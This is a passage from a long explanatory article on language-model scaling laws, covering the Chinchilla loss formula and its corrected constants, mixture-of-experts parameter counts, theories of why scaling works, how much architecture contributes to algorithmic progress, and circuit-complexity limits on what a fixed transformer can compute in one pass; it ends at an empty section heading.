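*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the groups also counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which mainly convert tokens into lists of numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. One of the smallest models in the 2020 study, with two layers and a width of 128, has about 0.4 million parameters without the embedding parameters and 7 million with them. For the largest models, the embedding parameters add only about 5 per cent.

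### The formula, worked through

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the model's loss.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and B are coefficients, which set how much loss comes from having a finite model and finite data.
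- α and β are exponents, which set how fast those two losses shrink as N and D grow.

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, they give

406.4 ÷ (70 billion)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

410.7 ÷ (1.4 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The same calculation for other sizes shows what each kind of growth would achieve:

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from finite model | Loss from finite data | Total loss |
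|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 0.3 trillion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.066 | 0.163 | 1.92 |
| 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.083 | 0.134 | 1.91 |
| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.066 | 0.134 | 1.89 |
| 280 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.052 | 0.111 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.163 | 1.85 |

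Doubling Chinchilla's parameters alone lowers the loss by only about 0.02, and doubling both parameters and data lowers it by about 0.05. Without more data, even an infinitely large model would not get the loss below 1.85. Quadrupling both parameters and data would also lower the loss to that level.

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 14.4 per cent (e^−1.94), and doubling the parameters raises this to 14.7 per cent. But small changes in loss can go with noticeable changes in ability. The formula predicts that the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only about 0.06, yet their MMLU scores were 7.6 percentage points apart.

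### Correcting the constants

The published constants contained mistakes. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the results of 240 training runs from a graph in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. When they fitted the same equation to these data, they got

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

One problem was that the original team rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The other was that the fitting program stopped before it found the best values, as the original team later confirmed. Stopping early also made the results look far too precise. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such narrow margins of error would have required about 600,000 training runs, when the original team probably had fewer than 500.

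The new constants resolve a contradiction in the original paper. If a developer has divided a fixed budget well, a small percentage increase in parameters should reduce the loss by as much as the same percentage increase in data. With the published constants, doubling Chinchilla's data reduces the loss by 0.029 and doubling its parameters reduces it by 0.018, which implies that Chinchilla was too large. The best ratio under those constants was about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team's other methods gave about 20. With the new constants, each doubling reduces the loss by about 0.017, and the best ratio is also about 20.

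The re-fit also raised the estimate of irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82, so the estimate is much less certain than its two decimal places suggest, and it would be risky to read it as a limit on intelligence. The form of the equation may also need to change, because it adds the effects of parameters and data separately, while a formula in *Skaling* (2026) lets them interact. On one large set of models, the newer formula cut the error in predicting the loss of larger models by about two-thirds, and it did better than the original in most of the other tests.

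### What does a parameter count stand for?

Parameters and data together determine how much compute training takes. For an ordinary transformer,

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

For each training token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. By this formula, training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations.

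Enlarging a model while keeping the text the same therefore also takes more compute. Saying that parameter count drives capability is shorthand for the joint effect of parameters, data and compute, and it can mislead. MT-NLG, a 2022 model with 530 billion parameters, had nearly twice as many parameters as Gopher and used about 1.7 times the training compute, but slightly less text. The Chinchilla formula gives both models a loss of about 1.99.

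A model's parameter count has also become a weaker guide to how much training it received. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train smaller models for much longer because they are cheaper to run. By the re-fitted formula, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters could match its loss if trained on 2.6 times as many tokens. Training it would take about 30 per cent more compute, but running it would take about half as much.

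### Which parameters count in a mixture of experts?

In a mixture-of-experts model, most parameters are inactive for any given token. The compute formula still works if N is the number of active parameters. Training a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active, takes about as much compute as training an ordinary 20-billion-parameter model on the same text. The loss formula is harder to adapt, because neither the total nor the active count can simply replace N.

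In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) varied the share of inactive experts while keeping training compute fixed. As the share rose, the best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones, and its loss fell. The extra parameters gave it more capacity, and because each token took less compute, it could train on more text.

When Abnar and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters, making the model sparser helped only up to a point, unless the model was very large for its compute budget. Beyond that point, the model used too few parameters for each token. In 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues had found that extra experts helped less as models grew, but they trained all their models on the same amount of text. Abnar and colleagues varied the amount of text and saw no such decline in the range they tested.

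In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), total parameter count accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in performance between models, and active parameter count for 64 per cent. Total count is therefore the better single measure of a sparse model's size, but a formula using both counts accounted for 99 per cent of the variation.

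A model's performance also seems to depend on how much computing it does for each token. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than denser models with the same loss. They suspect the sparser models did too little computing per token, though they say this needs more study. Letting models write out intermediate steps, which gives them more computing per question, helped mixture-of-experts models more than ordinary ones with a similar number of active parameters.

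Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a scaling law to sparse models with up to 79 billion parameters. At a fixed compute budget, predicted loss kept falling as models became sparser, down to the sparsest in their data, which had only 1.5 per cent of parameters active. Hardware limited this gain because very sparse models need a lot of memory and spend more time moving data between chips, so the same machines get through less training in a given time. For a cluster of four machines running for five days, the best model was less sparse, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest model's. Signal delays impose a similar trade-off on large brains.

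### Why do extra units help at all?

Scaling laws describe how loss falls but don't explain why. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is any property of the text that the network represents, such as whether a noun is plural. A transformer has a list of numbers for each token, and the length of that list is the model's width. The list defines a point in a space with one dimension per number, and each feature corresponds to a direction in that space.

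If two features are stored in perpendicular directions, the network can read one without interference from the other. But a space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 perpendicular directions, and a language model may have to represent more than 50,000 tokens as well as more abstract ideas. It could store the 4,000 most common features perfectly and ignore the rest, or store many more in nearly perpendicular directions and accept a little interference.

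Geometry determines how much interference there must be. When a network packs far more directions than dimensions into a space as evenly as possible, the squared overlap between any two is roughly

squared overlap ≈ 1 ÷ width

Here 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Doubling the width therefore halves the squared overlap, even if the network stores no new features.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this idea in a small artificial network that had to compress a list of features into far fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. One training setting controlled how many features the network tried to store. When it stored nearly all of them, its loss was inversely proportional to its width under a wide range of conditions. When it stored only the most common features, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies also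 followed one.

Real language models resembled the networks that stored nearly everything. In four families of openly available models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the squared overlaps between token directions fell roughly in proportion to 1/width. The part of the loss that depended on size fell in proportion to 1/width^0.91, close to the predicted 1/width. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grew roughly as width^2.5, so doubling the width required nearly six times as many parameters.

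This is good evidence that overlap contributes to the loss, but not that it is the main cause. Nobody changed the amount of superposition in a large language model to see whether its loss changed too. Wider models also tend to have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from depth. Their account also does not explain the effect of more data.

In *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, Scott Alexander gives an informal account of why more neurons might help someone solve an unfamiliar visual puzzle. He suggests that brains have more concepts than neurons to store them in, so each neuron has to serve several. With more neurons, the concepts would interfere less, and a person could search for a solution more accurately before losing track of the problem. He doubts that extra storage explains the benefit, since practising thousands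 of similar puzzles helps only a little.

Alexander quotes a friend who adds that a larger network has many ways to represent the same solution, so it can find one more easily. In Raman and O'Leary's model of noisy circuits, extra connections helped in a similar way until noise outweighed the benefit. The superposition account is still a guess as an explanation of human intelligence, because nobody has measured whether concepts overlap less in the brains of people who score higher on tests.

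### Rival theories of scaling

Other theories trace scaling laws to the structure of the data. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that the data a network learns from lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw data. Roughly speaking, the network divides this surface into patches and learns a simple rule for each. A larger network can use smaller patches, which fit better. Halving the width of every patch takes four times as many patches on a two-dimensional surface and 1,024 times as many on a ten-dimensional one. A network should therefore improve more slowly with size when its data have more underlying dimensions.

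Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed instead that networks learn separate skills, starting with the most useful. Suppose the skill ranked k is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.5. After learning the top n skills, the network still fails on a share of cases roughly proportional to 1/√n, so doubling the number of skills removes only about 30 per cent of the remaining failures. Each new skill takes up capacity but is needed less often than the last. The total loss falls smoothly even though the network learns each skill separately.

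In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that exponents in large language models don't depend on such details of the data. They combine the effect of width with separate effects of depth and training time, and predict that loss above the irreducible level falls as the one-sixth power of compute. Halving that part of the loss would then take 64 times the compute (2^6), versus about 49 times under the re-fitted Chinchilla formula. Their equation fits three families of models well, although they say one, Pythia, has too few sizes to test width and depth thoroughly.

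The theories differ most clearly in what they predict when the data change. If the data's structure sets the exponent, then language, images and speech should scale at different rates. Hestness and colleagues did measure exponents ranging from 0.07 to 0.35, but those tasks also used different networks and measures of error, so the comparison doesn't show that the data caused the difference. Liu and Gore suggest that both kinds of theory could be right at different stages of training, with the data mattering more early on. Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, lists several experiments in which the architecture or training method also changed the exponent, which is hard to explain with any theory that relies on the data alone.

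### Has pre-training stopped improving by 2026?

These scaling laws describe pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to make the model better at solving problems and following instructions.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the perplexity of 13 OpenAI models after pre-training, going back to GPT-3.5. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss (perplexity = e^loss). OpenAI measured all the models on the same private sample of its computer code.

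Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year in relative terms at the earlier rate and by about 17 per cent at the later one. The faster trend covers less than a year, so its slope could easily change. But the data support the conclusion of *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) that pre-training has not levelled off. The loss of Anthropic's models has also kept falling, according to figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

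These measurements track loss over time, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from size. A company may change the parameter count, data, compute and training methods all at once between models. A faster fall in loss is therefore not evidence that each extra parameter helps more than it used to.

Loss also leaves out what a model gains after pre-training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open reasoning models that were released at different times but had the same loss after pre-training. Their scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose about half as fast as the scores of the best open models overall (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). Much of the recent progress in open models would therefore have happened without improvement in predicting text, though Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

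## Does a better architecture change how a network scales?

Scaling laws for language models describe what happens when developers enlarge one design. A better design can lower a law's coefficient, which saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, or raise its exponent, which saves a larger proportion as the network grows.

A made-up example shows how much it matters whether a new design changes the coefficient or the exponent. Suppose that a standard network's reducible loss, the part above the irreducible loss, is 1.00 after 10^18 training operations and falls as compute^−0.10. One new design has the same exponent but a coefficient about 7 per cent lower. Another has the same loss as the standard network at 10^18 operations but an exponent of −0.12. Each design's saving is how many times as much compute the standard network would need to reach the same loss.

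| Training compute | Standard network: loss | Lower coefficient: loss | Saving | Higher exponent: loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 2 × | 1.00 | none |
| 10^20 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 2 × | 0.58 | 2.5 × |
| 10^22 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 2 × | 0.33 | 6.3 × |
| 10^24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 2 × | 0.19 | 16 × |

With a million times the starting compute, the high-exponent design has a reducible loss of 10^(−0.12 × 6) ≈ 0.19. The standard network needs 10^(0.72 ÷ 0.10) = 10^7.2 times the starting compute to reach the same loss, about 16 times as much as the high-exponent design.

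The standard network can match the low-coefficient design with twice the compute, so a larger size can substitute for the better design at a fixed rate. No fixed multiple of compute will let the standard network keep up with a design that has a higher exponent. Small experiments can hide this difference, because the low-coefficient design outperforms the higher-exponent one below about 3 × 10^19 operations.

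### What attention changed

Before transformers, most language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary in a fixed-length list of numbers, which it updates after every token. For the first word of a 1,000-token passage to help predict the last, information about it has to remain in the summary through nearly a thousand updates.

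In a transformer, attention lets each position draw directly on any earlier position. For every token, the layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at one position by the key at another, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for that pair. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to average the values. In "the elephant moved the log because it was strong", the scores for "it" might be 3 for "elephant", 1 for "log" and 0 for "moved". If the other words are ignored, the weights are proportional to e^3, e^1 and e^0, so "elephant" gets about 84 per cent of the weight, "log" 11 per cent and "moved" 4 per cent.

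A transformer links any two tokens in the same number of steps, however far apart they are. It uses the same parameters to compute the link between neighbouring tokens and between tokens a thousand places apart, and the pattern of links changes with every sentence. A brain would need a physical fibre for each such link, and the fibre would take up room even when idle. A transformer's links require computation instead, and 1,000 tokens form about half a million pairs.

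The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the change to neural networks that comes closest to testing the view that intelligence depends on how well a network's units communicate. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. The transformers' use of long contexts also gave them a better scaling exponent for parameters, as Chen, Vegesna and colleagues note in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026).

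Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the gap between LSTMs and transformers changes with training compute. They trained both at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and tuned the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, for each. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. This ratio nearly quadrupled while the transformer's own compute rose roughly 30-fold.

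The same researchers then built a transformer without four later refinements, including newer methods for encoding word order and keeping the network's internal values stable. This version needed more compute than the modern one but had nearly the same exponent. Years of smaller improvements to the transformer therefore mostly lowered the coefficient, whereas replacing the LSTM changed how the network scaled.

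The comparison used a plain, single-layer LSTM and excluded later recurrent designs. Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on how to scale LSTMs and acknowledge that better tuning might narrow the gap. Engineers have worked far more on the transformer, which could make any older architecture look worse than it is.

### Do transformers always scale best?

In 2022, Yi Tay and colleagues compared about ten architectures, most of them transformer variants, and found that the best one at one size was not always the best at another. The ranking could change because the architectures have different scaling exponents, as in the made-up example, or because the training settings suited a design at one size but not at another.

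How architecture affects scaling also depends on the task. Wang describes a 2025 study by Francesco Cagnetta and others that used artificial languages whose sentences have a nested structure, with small units forming larger ones. Convolutional networks improved faster with scale than transformers, in which every position could reach every earlier one. The convolutional networks had only local connections, combining neighbouring tokens first and then working outwards. This layout matched the rules that generated the sentences.

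Researchers who predict the forces on atoms have found something similar. When a molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it, and a network can either learn this from examples or have it built in. According to Wang, building it in changed the scaling exponents for parameters, data and compute. These results support the view that a design scales well when it suits the structure of the problem, but they don't support a general rule that more connectivity is better.

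### The case for fixed exponents

Liu and Gore doubt that the usual changes to a transformer can alter its exponents. Their equation in full is

loss = a ÷ (training time)^(1/3) + b ÷ width + c ÷ depth + irreducible loss

Training time here means the number of training steps, weighted by the learning rate. The cube root comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As predictions get sharper, softmax weakens the training signal, and according to the analysis, training slows at roughly the same rate for many kinds of data. The width term comes from superposition, the overlap between stored features.

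Most layers in a transformer seem to make similar small corrections, so adding layers works like averaging more noisy estimates, and doubling the depth halves the depth term of the loss. If the layers acted as successive steps of one smooth calculation, then under the theory the term would fall as 1 ÷ depth³, and doubling the depth would remove seven-eighths of it. Because the exponent depends on what the layers do, a different design might change it.

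In this account, architecture and data determine a, b and c, which still matter in practice because they determine, for example, the best shape for a network. In the Chinchilla experiments, the best width was about 64 times the number of layers. Ratios from about 20 to 180 raised the reducible loss by less than 5 per cent, which would explain why Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that shape hardly mattered.

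When Liu and Gore let the exponent for training time vary in four Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37, close to the predicted one-third. But Pythia and the other two families they used, Chinchilla and Farseer, are all ordinary transformers, so agreement among them suggests only that the exponents are stable within one broad design. The LSTM experiments suggest that another design could have different exponents.

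### An attempt to change the exponent

Liu and Gore expect that running a transformer's layers in a loop would change only the coefficients of the scaling law. Chen and colleagues tested looping and several related changes and reached a different conclusion about some of them.

They started from the idea that deep transformers waste some of their depth. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which grows through the network, so a late layer's output is a small share of the total and changes it little. Their fix, which they call a boundary operator, rescales the total at certain points and adds back the output of the network's first few layers. This takes almost no extra computation.

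They also tried model growth, which means training a shallow network and copying its middle layers partway through to make it deeper. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so early in training a deep network may spend compute on layers it can't yet use. In the best version, the middle section began as two copies and grew to four.

For each design, Chen and colleagues tuned the training settings and chose the best balance of parameters and text. They then trained models with 10^18 to 10^20 operations and calculated how much compute each design saved over a standard transformer.

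| Change to the standard transformer | Saving at 10^18 operations | Saving at 10^20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| More layers, no operator | 1.08 × | 1.08 × |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 × | 1.25 × |
| Boundary operator and two copies of the middle section | 1.19 × | 1.34 × |
| The same, growing to four copies during training | 1.30 × | 1.55 × |

Extra layers alone gave a constant saving, while the operator and growth gave savings that increased with compute. Looping, in which the copies share one set of parameters, did slightly worse than separate copies at every scale, so sharing parameters affected the coefficient but not the exponent.

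Two further tests support the depth explanation. When Chen and colleagues enlarged their models only in width, the operator's advantage stopped growing. They also decoded each network's prediction after every layer to see when it came close to its final form. This took 20 layers in a deep standard transformer, 24 in a network of the same depth with the operator, and 36 in the growing model.

To check whether the trend would continue, the researchers trained a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the compute of the largest run in their fit. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. According to the fitted curves, a standard transformer would need 1.8 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and this factor would rise to 2.7 at 10^25 operations. The growing model also matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about a twentieth of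 the compute, but the two models had different training data, so most of that gap may not come from architecture.

The exponent does change over the range measured, but only slightly. The savings imply that the growing model's exponent is about 4 per cent higher than the standard transformer's. The growing model's saving over the standard transformer rose by a fifth as compute increased a hundredfold, whereas the transformer's saving over the LSTM nearly quadrupled as compute increased thirtyfold.

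A difference this small doesn't settle the dispute. Liu and Gore claim only that their equation holds for large, well-trained models. Between 10^18 and 10^21 operations, smaller effects that the equation leaves out could look like a change of exponent. If the savings were still growing at 10^24 operations, it would be hard to argue that the exponents are fixed. The network with the boundary operator also lost its growing advantage when Chen and colleagues gave it the standard transformer's settings. Imperfect tuning could therefore explain why earlier researchers missed such effects, but it could also make an advantage appear to grow when it doesn't.

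### How much progress has come from better methods?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by estimating how much of models' improvement came from extra compute and attributing the rest to better methods. On this basis, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that methods made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. A developer in 2023 could supposedly match an older model with 1/22,000 of the compute.

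Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. At about 10^15 operations, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, together cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Their separate reductions multiply to 21.7, so the changes partly overlapped. Including published estimates for better data, mixture-of-experts models and tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) brought the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

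Most of the gap closes if savings grow with scale. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the savings are

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of this. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the figure of 352 depends on extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. A modest error in the exponent would change the figure several-fold.

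Savings that grow with scale also make the rate of algorithmic progress depend on the baseline it is measured against. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency improves by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, even though no new algorithm is introduced, but it doesn't improve at all relative to ordinary transformers. The second result assumes that experts give a constant twofold saving, and some of the work that Chen and colleagues cite suggests that this saving grows too.

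Estimates based on newer models are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* summarises a 2025 study by Ho and others, which placed the results of many benchmarks on one scale and compared them with estimates of training compute. The study estimated that developers needed about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. The studies collected in Epoch AI's article on the drivers of progress have margins of error that together run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The article gives a personal best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. This guess includes training after the text-prediction stage.

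### How much of that is architecture?

"Algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for a quantity that includes every source of improvement except compute. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, which was released in 2019. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the two models would differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million. Epoch AI notes that their architectures aren't very different, so something else must explain much of the improvement.

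Better training data is a strong candidate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 collection draws on far more of the web and uses a trained filter to pick out useful pages.

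Even the factor of 3.7 overstates the contribution of architecture, because a recipe also includes the optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes) and the learning-rate schedule. The gains from changing the recipe and changing the text also overlap. Switching both improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 would give 44-fold.

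Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly mattered. Many innovations of those years made large training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and small experiments don't measure that benefit. Carefully selected text may also help small models more than large ones, which have room for data of mixed quality. Both recipes they compared at the extremes were for transformers, so their figures leave out the largest architectural change, the move away from LSTMs.

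The studies below used different baselines and measures of performance, so their figures for the savings from different kinds of change are only roughly comparable.

| Change | Kind | Compute saving | Does it grow with scale? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | Architecture | 7.9 to 29 × measured, 352 × extrapolated | Yes | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Boundary operator | Architecture | 1.12 to 1.25 × | Slightly | Chen and colleagues |
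| Boundary operator, copied layers and growth | Architecture and training method | 1.30 to 1.55 × | Slightly | Chen and colleagues |
| Muon in place of AdamW | Optimiser | About 1.4 × | No | Chen and colleagues |
| Chinchilla's balance | Division of compute | 3.7 × extrapolated | Yes | Gundlach and colleagues |
| 2019 to 2025 recipes | Architecture and training method | 3.7 × | Unknown | Patel and Han |
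| 2019 to 2025 text | Data | 12.0 × | Unknown | Patel and Han |

Capability per parameter has also risen quickly, which poses the same problem. In *Densing law of LLMs* (2025), Chaojun Xiao and colleagues define a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match it, divided by its own parameter count. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. They found that the highest density among open models doubled about every three and a half months.

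Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to a model's ability, but density can rise without any change in architecture. Training a small model on more text raises density, and so does distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's capability with 40 per cent fewer parameters.

### Does design matter more than size?

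Over the decade to 2023, compute contributed more than methods. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training compute rose by about seven orders of magnitude and efficiency by a little over four. Even if architecture had produced the entire efficiency gain, it would account for less than two-fifths of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

The balance seems to have shifted since then. In December 2026, Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 training operations, including some that were ahead of all earlier models. This is strong evidence that developers can improve models a great deal without enlarging their training runs to match, but much weaker evidence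 that better architectures are responsible, because algorithmic progress here includes changes to data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan also describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find better methods.

Apart from the transformer, the gains from architecture have been modest compared with the growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. That is more than the 3.7-fold saving in compute that Patel and Han measured, in small models, from six years of published model recipes.

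The transformer is the best evidence for the view that design matters more than size, and it is more direct than any comparison of brains. It succeeded because it changed how parts of a network communicate. But the benefit of that change depended on size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms add to capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them. The transformer was a less extreme case. It already reduced the compute needed about eightfold at 10^15 operations, but a saving of several hundredfold, if the extrapolation is right, required ten million times as much compute.

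## Are there tasks that no number of parameters can make a fixed architecture do?

The strictest version of the view that architecture limits intelligence is that some tasks are impossible for a given design at any size. Theorists have come close to proving this for transformers. A transformer processes all the tokens in a text in parallel, which makes it fast to train, but it passes them through its layers only once before producing the next token. It may therefore be unable to do a task that needs more sequential steps than its layers provide, and widening the layers doesn't add steps.

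### Five cups and a thousand swaps

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps two of them. The final order of the cups depends on the sequence of swaps, not just on how often each swap occurred. If the first swap exchanges the cups in places 1 and 2 and the second exchanges those in places 2 and 3, ABCDE becomes BCADE. If the same two swaps happen in reverse order, it becomes CABDE. Keeping track of a lamp that someone switches on and off a thousand times is much easier, because only the total number of switches matters.

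One person following 1,000 swaps needs 1,000 steps, but a team can finish in ten rounds. First, 500 people each work out the combined effect of two consecutive swaps. Then 250 people each combine two consecutive results, and the pairing continues until a single rearrangement is left. Ten rounds are enough because 2^10 = 1,024. People work in parallel within a round, but each round needs the results of the one before.

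Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. With this method, it is 10 for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. Nobody has found a way to keep the depth fixed for lists of any length without an impossibly large team.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC0 when it answers in one pass. A problem is in TC0 if circuits made of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve it with the same number of layers however long the input is. The number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial, such as the square or cube, of the input's length. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT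 gate reverses its input.

TC0 is more powerful than it may sound, since it includes multiplying, dividing and sorting numbers. It also includes the lamp problem, because majority gates can be used for counting.

The proof replaces each part of a transformer with a small circuit. Attention averages information from every position in the text, and a few layers of majority gates can compute this average if the numbers don't have too many digits. A fixed number of transformer layers therefore becomes a fixed number of gate layers. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of binary digits grow with the logarithm of the text's length. For very long texts, this allows more precision than real models have, since they use a fixed number of digits.

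*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of this research, reports that transformers remain within TC0 even if their width, the number of values used to represent each token, grows polynomially with the length of the text.

### The unproved assumption

The five-cup task belongs to NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates each take only a few inputs but whose number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, much like the team's rounds. It is one of the hardest problems in NC1, in the sense that if TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in the class. Whether the task is beyond a single pass therefore depends on whether TC0 and NC1 differ. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) reports that the two are widely believed to differ, but nobody has proved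 it.

Unlike rearrangements of five cups, rearrangements of four break down into a few stages of counting, which TC0 circuits can carry out.

Merrill and Sabharwal list other tasks that are probably out of reach, such as solving systems of linear equations and checking whether a set of if-then rules is consistent. These tasks lie outside TC0 unless TC0 contains all of P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. That would be astonishing, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has ruled it out.

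Widely used assumptions in this field can turn out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that refutes the exponential-time hypothesis, as the theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Researchers had used that hypothesis to derive many results about how hard problems are. The refutation doesn't make TC0 and NC1 any more likely to be equal, but it is a reason not to treat the conjecture that they differ as a theorem.

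Recent progress hasn't brought a proof much closer either. In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a long-standing conjecture about computing with only addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof doesn't give a way to separate the traditional classes.

Computing the permanent of a square grid of numbers is one task where the limit needs no unproved assumption. Each way of picking one number from every row and column gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of those products. In 1999, Eric Allender proved that TC0 circuits can't compute it if the circuits for different input lengths follow a simple enough common pattern. David Chiang later showed that transformers fit such a pattern. So no fixed transformer can compute the permanent of every grid in one pass, however many parameters it has. But the permanent also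 seems to be hard for every other kind of computer, so this is little evidence of a weakness specific to transformers.

### How far away is the limit?

Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their result concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs. For any particular length, a big enough network could succeed. It could store the answer to every possible list, but the number of lists quickly becomes impractical. There are ten ways to swap two of five cups, so there are 10^20 lists of 20 swaps. The network could instead use more layers. If each round of the team's method took three layers, 30 layers would be enough for 1,000 swaps and 60 for a million.

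Adding parameters as depth therefore helps with this task in a way that adding them as width can't. The theorem shows that no single fixed transformer works for lists of every length, but it doesn't rule out a large one that handles every list people are likely to give it.

### Written steps, loops and tools

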